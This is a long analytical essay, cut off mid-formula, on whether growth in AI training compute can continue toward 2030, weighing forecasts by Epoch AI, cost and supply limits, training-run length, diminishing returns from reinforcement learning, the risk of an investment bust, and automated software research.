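In a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, Epoch AI kept its main forecast. It projected that training compute would grow 4× to 5× a year, and that leading models in 2030 would use 1,000 times as much as those in 2025. A cluster for such a model would cost about $200 billion to buy, close to 1 percent of US GDP. Epoch AI was less worried about data than before. It expected human-written text to run short but not data as a whole, because reasoning training uses compute to generate much of its own data. It also gave more attention to non-physical causes of a slowdown, including a change in investor sentiment and tight regulation. In separate work with the electricity research institute EPRI, Epoch AI forecast that the largest training runs in 2030 would draw 4 to 16 gigawatts.

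A footnote in the 2025 report helps explain why the forecast stops around 2030. Epoch AI expected the world's installed AI capacity to grow 2.3× a year, about half as fast as training compute. Training compute could grow faster than capacity because a frontier run used only about 2.5 percent of installed capacity while it was under way. If training compute grew 4.5× a year, that share would reach about 70 percent after five years if runs stayed the same length, or 24 percent if they became three times as long. Either way, training compute cannot keep outgrowing capacity at that pace for long after 2030.

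In November 2026, Epoch AI still wrote on its dashboard that these trends seemed set to continue through 2030. The forecast for chips has held up well so far. The 2024 study forecast that the number of chips produced would grow 1.3× to 2× a year and the speed of each new chip 1.44×, which together imply that the computing power produced would grow 1.9× to 2.9× a year. The dashboard's figure, which covers chips sold, is 2.5×. The forecast for training compute is harder to judge. The 2024 projection passes about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in September 2026, when the largest known training run was still Grok 4's, at 5 × 10²⁶. Training compute would have to grow about 4× a year from Grok 4's level to reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030.

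The biggest change is in the estimated growth of spending on training runs, from 2.5× a year in the 2024 study to 3.5× on the dashboard now. The 2025 report projected that developing one model in 2030 would cost billions of dollars, counting only the share of the cluster's lifetime used for that model. But at 3.5× a year, the cost of a single run would rise from $500 million for Grok 4 to more than $200 billion by the middle of 2030. Either cost growth will slow down a lot or the 2025 projection was far too low.

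### Earlier predictions of a slowdown

The debate began with OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018), better known as *AI and Compute*. OpenAI found that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown about tenfold a year since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months. It thought the trend could last "several more years". The largest runs used hardware that cost only millions of dollars, while the world spent $1 trillion a year on computer hardware, so companies could buy more chips. They could also move chips to training from inference, which still used most AI compute. But OpenAI expected cost to limit growth eventually. Its co-founder Greg Brockman told a committee of the US House of Representatives that OpenAI expected the trend to continue for five years with existing hardware technology.

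Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, calculated how soon such growth would become unaffordable. Compute was growing tenfold about every year, and its price was falling tenfold every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of the largest experiment would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Carey started from AlphaGo Zero's cost of $10 million and assumed that a technology company could spend at most $20 billion on one experiment, and the US government at most $200 billion, or 1 percent of GDP. Companies would reach their limit after 3.5 to 4.5 years and the government after 5 or 6. (These times are a few months too long because Carey made a small error in converting growth rates.) Special hardware that was 1,000 times cheaper could add 3 or 4 years. The trend would therefore end between about 2022 and 2028.

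The "AI and Compute" trend had already stopped. A 2021 forum post, *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, counted less than one doubling in the compute used for the largest training runs between 2018 and 2021, compared with about ten in the three years before. Staying on the trend would have required a run about 100 times the size of GPT-3, at a cost of $200 million to $1.5 billion. One reader objected that, by an earlier estimate, the compute used for AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing StarCraft, would have kept growth roughly on track. The writer replied that the estimate was probably wrong about how DeepMind had shared its chips among the many versions of the system. Epoch AI's later data, which cover many more models, also show a slowdown around 2018, though a milder one.

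*AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022), a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), returned to the original trend. At 2021 prices, a training run that kept to the trend would have cost over $450 million by the end of that year. If the trend continued, a single run would cost more than the whole search for the Higgs boson by May 2023 and more than US GDP by June 2026. Even if the amount of compute a dollar buys doubled every two years, the cost would pass GDP only 11 months later. Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would break within two to three years, and perhaps already had.

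Chips would run out at about the same time. CSET's *AI and Compute* estimated that data centers received 35 million AI chips a year, and that by December 2025 a training run that kept to the trend line would need all the chips in the world's data centers for three years. If the estimate were ten times too low, this would happen only a year later. The paper also doubted that developers could coordinate many more chips in one run than the 4,480 used in its largest example.

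Lohn and Musser were right that the trend could not last. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months, the largest training run in July 2025 would have used nearly a thousand times as much as Grok 4. But they were wrong to expect future progress to depend much more on efficiency than on large increases in compute. They had imagined a GPT-4 a hundred times the size of GPT-3, which would take at least 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train and cost about $200 million. Fourteen months after their paper appeared, OpenAI released the real GPT-4, which had used about half that much compute. By 2025, the leading AI supercomputers had more than 100,000 chips, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*.

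In March 2024, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, warned that even the slower trend, in which training compute doubles about every six months, was unsustainable (CNAS, 2024). Grok 4, released sixteen months later, used ten times as much training compute as Gemini 1.0 Ultra, the largest known model at the time of the report.

These forecasts have a mixed record. Growth of 10× a year ended earlier than the skeptics predicted, but growth of 4× to 5× a year continued after they expected compute to matter less. People inside the industry have also been too optimistic. Brockman's forecast proved wrong almost immediately. Cottier and colleagues note that in 2024 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected training runs to cost close to $1 billion that year and up to $10 billion within the next two years. A year later, Grok 4 cost about $500 million to train.

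### The size of the economy

The strongest objection is that growth has never come close to the limit Carey described. Developers have overcome engineering and supply problems, but they did so while training runs were tiny compared with the economy. Even Grok 4 cost only about 0.002 percent of US GDP. A run that cost a hundred times as much would still be too small to show whether a country would spend several percent of its income on AI.

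Carey's calculation still applies with current numbers. If the cost of the largest run keeps growing 3.5× a year, it reaches his $20 billion limit for companies in 2028 and his $200 billion limit for governments in 2030. At Cottier and colleagues' rate of 2.4×, it reaches them in 2029 and 2032. The slower trend has delayed the problem by several years without removing it. At 3.5× a year, the cost would grow from 1 percent of US GDP to more than 100 percent in about four years.

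Epoch AI's reply is that the limit depends on what AI can earn. Workers around the world receive about $60 trillion a year, so if AI could do much of their work, trillions of dollars of investment would pay off even for a fraction of that sum. Epoch AI illustrates this with a simple model in which consumption stays constant until AI automates the economy and is then unlimited. Suppose automation would arrive in 30 years but more investment could bring it forward to 20. With a discount rate of 2 percent, people would accept the following share of their normal consumption during the wait:

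(1 − 0.98²¹) ÷ (1 − 0.98³¹) ≈ 0.74

They would be willing to give up 26 percent of consumption every year, which for the United States comes to nearly $5 trillion.

Epoch AI calls these assumptions aggressive. Assuming unlimited consumption after automation makes almost any sacrifice worthwhile, and the model shows what a whole society might choose to pay, not what lenders and shareholders would provide. The argument is more convincing for the years to 2030, when the projected $200 billion cluster would still cost only about 1 percent of US GDP. After that, even very successful AI could not sustain the present growth in spending. Epoch AI notes that in standard economic models, full automation could make economic growth ten or more times faster. A tenfold increase would raise growth from the usual 2 or 3 percent a year to 20 or 30 percent, while spending that grows 3.5× a year rises by 250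 percent.

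## The case that compute growth must slow

Compute growth could slow well before it reaches a physical limit. Epoch AI expects growth to continue to 2030, but some of its researchers have argued in its newsletter for an earlier slowdown. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) explains that authors in the newsletter give their own views, not the institute's. The arguments concern different quantities: a developer's total compute, its share of the world's compute, and the length of a single training run.

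### Longer waits for returns

In September 2025, Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI predicted that the rapid growth of compute was "likely to slow down soon". They note that nobody knows how much a far larger computing system would earn. The second phase of xAI's Colossus data center already needed nearly $10 billion of hardware, and a thousandfold expansion would cost at least a thousand times as much. Edelman and Ho therefore expect investors to pay for expansions of about ten times, waiting after each one until the developer has deployed a product before deciding whether to pay for the next. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip makers reacted with disbelief.

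The wait gets longer as the steps get bigger, because larger purchases depend on slower suppliers.

| What the developer needs | Compute investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | about 0 |
| Purchased chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| A new data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data center or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
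| A major upgrade of a chip plant | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip plant | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Cloud companies rent out hundreds or a few thousand chips at a few days' notice, enough for a training run of about 10²⁴ FLOP. Meta waited six months when it bought 10,000 more chips for a research cluster. Expanding a chip plant requires machines, largely from the Dutch company ASML, that take 12 to 18 months to arrive. Installing them and getting production running well takes more time. A new plant takes about three years to build, judging by the one the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC is building in Arizona, and permits and preparation can add years.

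From these figures, Edelman and Ho conclude that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year of lead time. That estimate depends heavily on the last row. Between purchased chips (using the middle of the range) and the upgrade of a chip plant, investment grows about 170-fold and lead time grows by a year and a half, which is only 8 months per tenfold increase. Edelman and Ho are also inconsistent about the rate. Near the end of their essay, they call it plausible that lead times grow by "4 months instead of 8 months" per tenfold increase, as if they had estimated 8 months rather than a year.

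They illustrate the effect with OpenAI, which they thought had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2× a year. A trillion dollars is 67 times as much, so without delays the time needed is

log₁₀ 67 ÷ log₁₀ 2.2 = 1.82 ÷ 0.342 ≈ 5.3 years

which ends around 2030. With longer lead times, Edelman and Ho expect OpenAI to get there around 2035.

The delay in the forecast is this long because each investment decision has to wait for the results of the one before, so the delays add up. Lead times grow by one year per tenfold increase in compute, and OpenAI's compute would grow by 1.82 orders of magnitude, so its lead time would end up 1.8 years longer. If investors ordered each expansion on the old schedule and it only arrived later, OpenAI would reach a trillion dollars in about 2032, earlier than forecast.

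Edelman and Ho describe this adjustment only in words, but a simple calculation gives about the same date. Each step of 2.2× growth is 0.342 orders of magnitude and at first takes one year. If every tenfold increase adds a year to the time a step takes, each step takes 0.342 years longer than the last. The first five steps then take 1, 1.34, 1.68, 2.03 and 2.37 years. With the final third of a step, the total is 9.3 years, which ends at the start of 2035. If every tenfold increase adds 8 months instead, the date is 2033, and if it adds 4 months, the date is 2032.

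The forecast therefore depends on investors waiting. Edelman and Ho concede that investors might not have to wait if better tests of a model's economic value let them judge returns before deployment. Developers also learn something about demand every month from the capacity they already have. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026) reports that the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August. That growth is strong evidence of demand, but investors can't tell from it what ten times as much compute would earn.

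Some lenders didn't wait for that signal. Anthropic announced a $50 billion infrastructure program in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of debt for the program, much of it arranged before Anthropic's revenue jumped. To protect themselves, the lenders are paying out the largest part, $34.5 billion for chips, in about 16 stages, and the supplier Broadcom guarantees most of it. But these stages depend on the delivery of equipment, not on sales of the resulting products, so they don't create the wait that Edelman and Ho describe.

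Spending has also grown faster than they assumed. Their 2.2× came from OpenAI's compute spending, which rose from about $6 billion in mid-2024 to $13 billion a year later. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has since committed to spending about $50 billion in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page puts the growth of compute spending at 3× a year for OpenAI and 4× for Anthropic, which spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. If OpenAI's $15 billion stock grew 3× a year, it would pass a trillion dollars in 2029.

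One year of fast growth doesn't refute the forecast, because no developer has yet taken the steps with the longest lead times. Edelman and Ho also said that training compute could keep growing 5× a year for another one to two years, as developers moved compute from other uses to training.

Plans for the largest sites give the forecast some support. In the list Epoch AI published in June 2026, Colossus 2 sets a record of 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026, and no site exceeds it until October 2027, when a Google site called Goodnight should reach 2 million. That is an increase of about 80 percent, whereas the recent trend of doubling every seven months implies two doublings over the same period. Sites that Epoch AI doesn't track may fill the gap, and schedules change. In 2025, Edelman and Ho gave late 2029 or 2030 as the date for Meta's Hyperion, but the 2026 list shows 3.7 million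 H100-equivalents there by January 2028.

Edelman and Ho accept that developers can shorten lead times. The first phase of Colossus took 122 days to build instead of the usual one to two years. Developers can also apply for permits before they have funding, and a government that treated AI as a national emergency could speed up construction. Edelman and Ho still expect a slowdown, but they are more confident that growth will slow than about how much.

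### The share left to take

OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute has been growing faster than the world's total, which can continue only while other users have compute for them to take over. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the two companies used 15 to 20 percent of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. The five developers with the most compute, which also include Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, probably used less than half. The rest probably includes compute used by smaller developers, by companies that run downloadable models, and for other AI systems, such as those that generate images or choose what people see on social media.

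Epoch AI's later estimates for the five add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. That is 38 percent of the total if 16 million were running, or 51 percent if slower installation meant only 12 million were. OpenAI and Anthropic alone had about 2.9 million, or 18 to 24 percent. You's estimate is therefore near the low end of the range implied by the newer figures.

In his example, the two companies start with 20 percent and grow 4× a year while the world's stock grows 3×. Their share then rises by a third each year:

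share after *t* years = 20% × (4 ÷ 3)*ᵗ*

It doubles in about two and a half years. The last column of the table shows what happens if the world's stock grows only 2.5× a year, the rate at which additions have grown since 2024.

| Years from start | Share if the world grows 3× | Share if the world grows 2.5× |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 27% | 32% |
| 2 | 36% | 51% |
| 3 | 47% | 82% |
| 4 | 63% | over 100% |
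| 5 | 84% | |

In either case, the companies can't keep growing their compute 4× a year into the 2030s unless world supply grows faster. The limit comes sooner if Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are growing as fast. Five developers that start with 38 percent of world supply and grow 4× a year while it grows 3× would be using all of it in less than three and a half years.

After that, a developer's compute could grow 4× a year only if the world's stock did too. Epoch AI estimates that price-performance is rising 1.49× a year, so capital spending would have to grow by 4 ÷ 1.49, or about 2.7× a year. You notes that the hyperscalers' spending has been growing about 1.7× a year. At that rate, compute would grow about 2.5× a year. If spending were $1 trillion in 2027, as he supposes, growth of 2.7× a year would bring it to $2.7 trillion in 2028, $7 trillion in 2029 and $19 trillion in 2030. Even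 $1 trillion is almost 1 percent of world output. You thinks such growth would be feasible only if AI began to speed up the whole economy dramatically.

It is hard to say when the two companies will run out of headroom. Much of the remaining compute is under long-term contracts, so getting it may be expensive. Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 from xAI for up to $15 billion a year, more than it spent on all its compute in 2025. Rental prices for chips rose about 30 percent that year. Other users want more compute too, and Epoch AI's newsletter estimated in May that demand for tokens was growing about 10× a year while the capacity to produce them grew 3× to 4×.

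OpenAI's plans already imply somewhat slower growth. The company forecasts a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 at the end of the year, its power capacity will have grown 2.5× a year since 2025, compared with about 3× a year before. If computation per watt improves as it did from 2023 to 2025, its computing capacity would grow about 3.4× a year, down from 4×.

You doesn't expect progress to stop when the headroom runs out. Chips would still improve, the total stock of them would still grow, and developers could train new models with the compute they had. He also leaves open whether OpenAI and Anthropic will slow to the industry's pace or earn enough to raise the industry's pace to theirs.

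### Training runs that last too long

Longer training runs have supplied about a third of the growth in frontier training compute since 2018, but at some point lengthening them further stops being worthwhile, because chips and algorithms improve while a run is under way. A developer with a fixed release date can start now, or wait and train for less time with better chips and methods.

Suppose the release is at time *T*, the run starts at time *S*, and the amount that a run can achieve per month grows at a continuous yearly rate *g*. The run's total achievement is then proportional to

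e^(*gS*) × (*T* − *S*)

Setting the derivative with respect to *S* to zero shows that the best length, *T* − *S*, is 1 ÷ *g* years. The forum post *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"* gives this derivation but disputes the conclusion.

Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve 3× a year and price-performance 1.35×. The rate *g* is therefore ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.40, and the best run length is 0.715 years, or 8.6 months. Efficiency improves about 12 percent a month. A developer that starts a 12-month run one month late loses 8 percent of the running time but gains 12 percent in efficiency, and ends up about 3 percent ahead. With a 6-month run, the same delay loses 17 percent of the running time, and the developer ends up about 6 percent behind.

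Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for the limit on run length is 6.1 to 14.2 months. The main uncertainty is algorithmic progress, which Epoch AI thinks could plausibly be anywhere from 2× to 6× a year. The formula gives a best length of 12 months at 2× and less than 6 months at 6×. Runs have been getting 1.4 times longer each year, so Epoch AI expects them to reach the limit around May 2027, with an interval of August 2025 to September 2029. After that, training compute would lose the factor of 1.4 in annual growth that came from longer runs, unless something replaced it.

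Epoch AI's earlier analysis, *The longest training run*, found a much tighter limit of less than 3 months on training runs for developers that could not upgrade their hardware during a run, and a limit of 1.2 years for those that could. Epoch AI now thinks engineers can add new chips partway through, so it no longer treats a growing budget as a strong reason to wait before starting a run.

Developers can respond to the limit by building clusters faster or by spreading a run over more of them. Both require more chips, so the limit becomes a supply problem and the other two arguments apply again. The formula also assumes that a run keeps the methods it started with, but a developer that trains in stages can adopt better ones between stages. If algorithmic progress slowed, longer runs would make sense again. With no algorithmic progress at all, the best length would be more than three years.

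### Less progress from more compute

The philosopher Toby Ord expects progress to slow for a different reason. He doubts that extra compute will help developers as much as it used to, even if they can buy it. In February 2026, he wrote in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* that he expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026", and that scaling might become perhaps half as important to progress as before.

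Reinforcement learning is the trial-and-error stage of post-training that made reasoning models possible. Ord (2025) argued in *How well does RL scale?* that most of the improvement it brings comes from letting a model reason at greater length before it answers. Models also improve when they reason at the same length as before, but not enough to drive AI progress. A developer therefore has to pay for much of the gain again each time someone uses the model, and Ord expects these costs to rise steeply.

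Ord thought reinforcement learning could still grow about tenfold before it used as much compute as pre-training, and then tenfold again, because developers had already paid for a run of that size with GPT-4.5. Each tenfold increase multiplies total training compute by more than the last. If pre-training takes 1 unit of compute and reinforcement learning 0.1, the first increase raises the total from 1.1 to 2, which is less than double. The second raises it from 2 to 11, and a third would raise it from 11 to 101, or about nine times. Ord also expected new capacity and better engineering to keep progress going through 2026.

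Reinforcement learning also works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. Ord thinks scores on standard tests now exaggerate general progress, because the tests often measure the skills that developers train most heavily. Progress in other skills might therefore slow before the scores show it.

One objection in the discussion thread is that a model's value may rise faster than its cost. If a model's work were worth a constant hourly wage, doing tasks twice as long would be worth only twice as much, and a developer that had to more than double its compute to do them would lose out. But a customer might pay far more for a complete project than for the same hours of work in fragments. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* makes a similar point, that a $100,000 query might solve an open research problem that a $100 query can't. In such cases, spending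 much more on compute could be justified even if it brought poor returns on an ordinary test.

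## The case that overinvestment ends in a bust

Growth could also end abruptly if companies have built more computing capacity than customers will pay for. Spending could then fall sharply within a year or two. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, warned of such a reversal in June 2026, and some investment analysts have tried to predict when it will come. Their argument is compatible with AI being useful, and the BIS itself cites studies in which AI cut the time needed for particular tasks by 20 to 50 percent.

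### How a boom becomes a bust

This kind of boom starts with a real advance. Nobody knows how large the new market will be, but companies expect it to have only a few winners. Each would therefore rather lose money by building too much than risk losing the whole market by building too little.

A textbook model of competition shows the result. Suppose five companies compete for a market that will bring in $100 billion, and each company's share of the revenue equals its share of total capacity. If one company invests *x* billion dollars and its rivals together invest *Y*, then

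profit = 100 × *x* ÷ (*x* + *Y*) − *x*

Each company does best by investing $16 billion if the others do the same. It then earns $20 billion in revenue, a profit of $4 billion. If all five invested $10 billion instead, their market shares would be the same and each would make a profit of $10 billion. But a company that cut its investment to $10 billion alone would see its profit fall to $3.5 billion, so none cuts. If the market then brings in only half the revenue they expected, each loses $6 billion. With just two competitors, each would invest $25 billion and would break even if revenue were half what they expected.

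The companies also rely on similar forecasts, so they tend to make the same mistake at once. This can hurt them even while demand is growing. If customers need 100 units of capacity in one year, 200 in the next and 260 in the third, suppliers must add 100 units and then only 60. Orders fall by 40 percent although demand is still growing by 30 percent. Companies that had prepared for another doubling would have 140 units too many. BCA Research's *When Capex Booms Turn Into Busts* (2025) finds that investors in earlier booms overlooked that adoption follows an S-shaped curve, which levels off after a steep middle part, and underestimated how far prices would fall.

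Suppliers can make the boom bigger by financing their customers, who can then order more than they could otherwise afford. Chip makers and hyperscalers buy stakes in AI developers or smaller cloud companies, which promise in return to buy chips or computing power for several years. The BIS calls this circular financing. If a customer fails, its supplier loses both a buyer and an investment. In a related arrangement, Meta plans to issue $95 billion of securities with support from the chip makers Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays a Financial Times report.

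Chip owners can't wait long for demand to catch up. Epoch AI estimates that a dollar buys 49 percent more chip performance each year, so once chips are no longer scarce, the rent on an old one should fall by about a third a year (1 ÷ 1.49 ≈ 0.67), even if it still works perfectly.

The bust begins when some companies report disappointing returns. Investors start to doubt the others, which relied on the same forecasts, and the companies all cut their orders at the same time. Suppliers that borrowed to expand can no longer pay their debts. AI hardware has few other uses, so a company that needs cash has to sell its hardware to others in the industry, which may also be short of cash.

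### The warning from the BIS

The BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* applies this argument to the five largest hyperscalers, which it expects to spend over a trillion dollars on AI across 2025 and 2026. It suggests they are racing partly because they think only a few companies with superior technology will dominate. If returns disappoint, investors could suddenly withdraw financing and cause a "protracted investment bust". The BIS compares the AI boom with earlier ones in canals, railways, electrification and the internet, in which a real breakthrough attracted more capital than returns could justify and a recession followed.

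In a model of the race presented in the report, the industry's surplus (its revenue minus capital spending and debt payments) shrinks as competition pushes spending up. The surplus can become negative if AI turns out half as productive as expected and some of the financing deals collapse.

In the model from *The AI investment race* (Rungcharoenkitkul, 2026), investment is about 1.5 times the level that would be best for society, so about a third of the spending is excessive. If lower prices attract few new customers, investment rises to about three times that level. Larger booms end in deeper busts in the model, and the rush to commit money early makes a bust more likely.

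These results depend on the assumption that a few companies will take most of the market, which nobody can yet check. The BIS gives no date or probability for a bust. BIS economists Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees are less worried. In *Financing the AI boom* (2026), they judge the risks to the economy and the financial system to be moderate, though they think the boom can last only if AI companies meet high earnings expectations.

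### Two forecasts of the date

In November 2025, BCA Research's chief global strategist, Peter Berezin, and his colleagues expected the AI boom to end within 6 to 12 months. In January 2026, Dhaval Joshi, then another strategist at the firm, used a different method, described in GMT Eight's *Learning From History* (2026), to predict that the wave of AI investment would probably end that year.

Joshi started from US technology investment, which had reached a record 7.2 percent of GDP, compared with 6.4 percent around the time of the internet bubble. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because this share has been rising by about 0.7 percentage points a decade since 1950. To adjust for that, he took the change in the share over ten years and subtracted 0.7. The booms in personal computers, the internet and pandemic home working all ended after this excess reached about 1 to 1.5 points.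 The AI boom hadn't reached that level yet, but Joshi expected the hyperscalers' investment plans to push it that high by the end of 2026.

Spending was still rising steeply in the third quarter. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta made over $210 billion in capital expenditures, 22 percent more than in the second quarter and 84 percent more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). The companies' full-year forecasts leave about $205 billion to $225 billion for the fourth quarter, so spending may level off for a few months, but the forecasts don't imply a bust. Amazon has said it will spend considerably more in 2027 than the $220 billion it plans for 2026, according to *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht* (2026), an article on the German investment site aktiencheck.de.

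Berezin's 12 months have passed, and Joshi's forecast also looks wrong if the end of the wave means a fall in spending during 2026. But Joshi's limit may still have been accurate. The four companies spent about $96 billion more in the third quarter than a year earlier. At an annual rate, that is about 1.2 percent of US GDP, though some of the money goes abroad. Technology investment may therefore have reached the level at which earlier booms ended, even though spending continued to rise. Three earlier booms are too few to show how long spending can keep rising after reaching that level.

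Joshi has since moved the date. In August, he said that AI capital spending would most likely peak in late 2026 or the first half of 2027 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *There isn't just one AI bubble, strategist says*). He now stresses chip makers' profit margins, which he expects to collapse once supply catches up with demand. In January, he had also predicted a milder bust than the one in 2000, partly because he expected US interest rates to fall. But by the middle of the year, after the war in Iran had pushed up energy prices, the BIS reported that markets expected US rates to rise.

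Investors have become more nervous. Alphabet's shares fell 12.3 percent in one day in October, although its cloud revenue had doubled. BCA Research notes that asset prices peaked before investment in earlier booms, so the fall could be an early sign of a bust. But the evidence is weak. Alphabet and Meta shares also fell by 7 to 8 percent in July, according to NDTV Profit's *Amazon, Microsoft Double Down On AI Spending, Easing Chip Sector Concerns*, and neither company has cut its spending plans since. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) reports that 52 percent of fund managers in a November Bank of America survey expected at least one hyperscaler to announce a spending cut within six months. A cut by one company would matter much less than cuts by several together.

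### The reply

Many analysts answer that companies are building to serve customers who are already waiting. Futurum Group's *AI Capex 2026* (2026) notes that all the hyperscalers report being limited by supply, not demand. Third-quarter cloud revenue grew 103 percent at Google, 48 percent at Microsoft's Azure and 39 percent at Amazon. Microsoft lowered its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion in October, but it attributed the cut to late deliveries of outside capacity. The chips are also in use, and rents for them rose in 2026, which would be unlikely if there were already too many.

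The main buyers are also large, profitable companies, even though their spending now exceeds their cash from operations. Oxford Economics' *Beginning Of The End Or The End Of The Beginning?* (2026) found no evidence in May of diminishing returns or falling profit margins. *The AI boom and its risks* (Weidensteiner and Balz, 2026), a July report for Commerzbank on the danger of a bubble, concluded that the boom would probably continue for the time being. The buyers' customers seem committed as well. PYMNTS surveyed 180 senior technology executives at large US companies between May and July, and none planned to cut their AI budget.

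This is good evidence that a bust hasn't begun, but weaker evidence about 2028. High margins and full data centers are normal during a shortage, and the capacity companies are ordering now may open after the shortage has ended. The BIS warns that shortages can increase overinvestment, because companies sign long contracts to secure future supply. The five largest data center companies have disclosed more than $3 trillion of future spending commitments, according to 金融界's *美股科技巨头加码“烧钱”！AI支出承诺超3万亿美元* (2026). Alphabet accounts for over $1 trillion of that, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier. Meta's commitments include data center leases of up to 30 years that haven't started.

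Such contracts make a sudden cut harder, though some leases have exit clauses. The contracts also leave the companies owing more if demand disappoints. A bust could happen even if customers kept their AI budgets steady, because orders for new capacity depend on growth in demand.

### What a bust would do to compute

The stock of AI compute doesn't shrink when investment falls, because the old chips keep running. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025, so two thirds of it would have been less than a year old at the end of the year. The table shows how the stock would change in the following year if each dollar bought 49 percent more computing capacity and owners retired no chips. The first row uses the recent growth rate of hyperscalers' spending.

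| Spending on new capacity | Capacity added | Stock at year's end | Growth of the stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises by 70% | 5.07 | 8.07 | 2.7× |
| Stays the same | 2.98 | 5.98 | 2.0× |
| Falls by a third | 1.99 | 4.99 | 1.7× |
| Falls by half | 1.49 | 4.49 | 1.5× |
| Falls by 80% | 0.60 | 3.60 | 1.2× |

The stock would still double if spending stayed the same, and would grow by half if spending halved. A cut of one third would return investment to roughly the level that is best for society in Rungcharoenkitkul's model, and the world would still add as much capacity as it did the year before.

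Retirements have little effect on this, because few chips in the stock are old. If spending fell by half and owners also scrapped every chip that was more than a year old when the cut began, the stock would still grow from 3 units to 3.49. Owners would have little reason to scrap so many. An H100 and its supporting equipment draw 1.7 kilowatts, which costs about 14 cents an hour at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. A rent of $2 an hour could fall by 90 percent and still cover the electricity. If rents fell that far, the owner might go bankrupt, but the next owner would probably keep the chip running.

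The 49 percent figure is less certain in a bust. If sales collapsed, chip makers might delay new generations, or they might cut prices, which would let each dollar buy more. Even with no improvement, halved spending would add 1 unit and increase the stock by a third.

A bust would affect new training runs more than the total stock of compute. If the stock grew only 1.5× a year and runs stayed the same length, keeping training compute growing 5× a year would require a frontier run's share of world capacity to rise from Epoch AI's estimate of 2.5 percent to about 8 percent after one year, 28 percent after two and 93 percent after three. Enough chips would exist for the first year or two, but frontier developers would find it harder to pay for them, because they depend on money from investors and hyperscalers, who would be cutting back. A developer short of money would probably keep the capacity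 that serves paying customers and reduce its experiments or postpone its next large run.

A bust would also take time to affect the largest training runs. Data centers take one to two years to build, and companies would probably finish many of those already under construction. A cut in orders in 2027 would mainly mean fewer new giant data centers in 2028 and 2029. Computing power would become cheaper to rent, so smaller developers could afford training runs that are too expensive for them today. A company with plenty of cash could buy a failed rival's data centers and train a larger model than it had planned.

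## The case that automated research makes up for slower compute growth

AI progress could keep its present pace despite slower compute growth if algorithms improved faster. If training compute grew 2.5× a year instead of 5×, algorithms would have to improve 6× a year instead of 3×. Some researchers think AI systems can speed up algorithmic progress that much. These systems already do part of the research, and the improvements they find make the next systems better at finding more.

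*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, by the research organisation Forethought, calls this the software feedback loop. AI could also design better chips or, with robots, build more of them, but the software loop is the most likely to help during a compute shortage because it needs no new factories.

### Returns to software research

Research gets harder as people use up the easy ideas, so better AI researchers don't guarantee faster progress. The outcome depends on the returns to software research, *r*. Each time the total research effort put into AI software doubles, the software's efficiency rises by a factor of 2ʳ.

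For example, suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can do twice as much research a month. If *r* is 2, the next doubling requires 1.4 times as much research as the last, so it takes 0.7 times as long. If *r* is 0.5, the next doubling requires four times as much research and takes twice as long.

| Doubling of efficiency | Months if *r* = 2 | Months if *r* = 1 | Months if *r* = 0.5 |
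|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2nd | 8.5 | 12 | 24 |
| 3rd | 6.0 | 12 | 48 |
| 4th | 4.2 | 12 | 96 |
| 5th | 3.0 | 12 | 192 |

If *r* is above 1, progress speeds up, which people call a software intelligence explosion; if it is below 1, the loop fades. With *r* = 2, the formula fits an unlimited number of doublings into 41 months, which is impossible if each new model takes weeks to train. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that unlimited growth in a finite time requires the time each loop takes to fall rapidly toward zero. Growth can still be faster than exponential without this.

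Automated research could also make up for slower compute growth for a while even if *r* is below 1 and the feedback loop fades. Raising algorithmic progress from 3× to 6× a year means improving algorithms 1.6 times as fast, measured in orders of magnitude. A large, one-time increase in research effort might achieve that for some years.

Researchers estimate *r* from past growth. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, show that when progress is steady,

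*r* = ln(yearly factor for software efficiency) ÷ ln(yearly factor for research effort)

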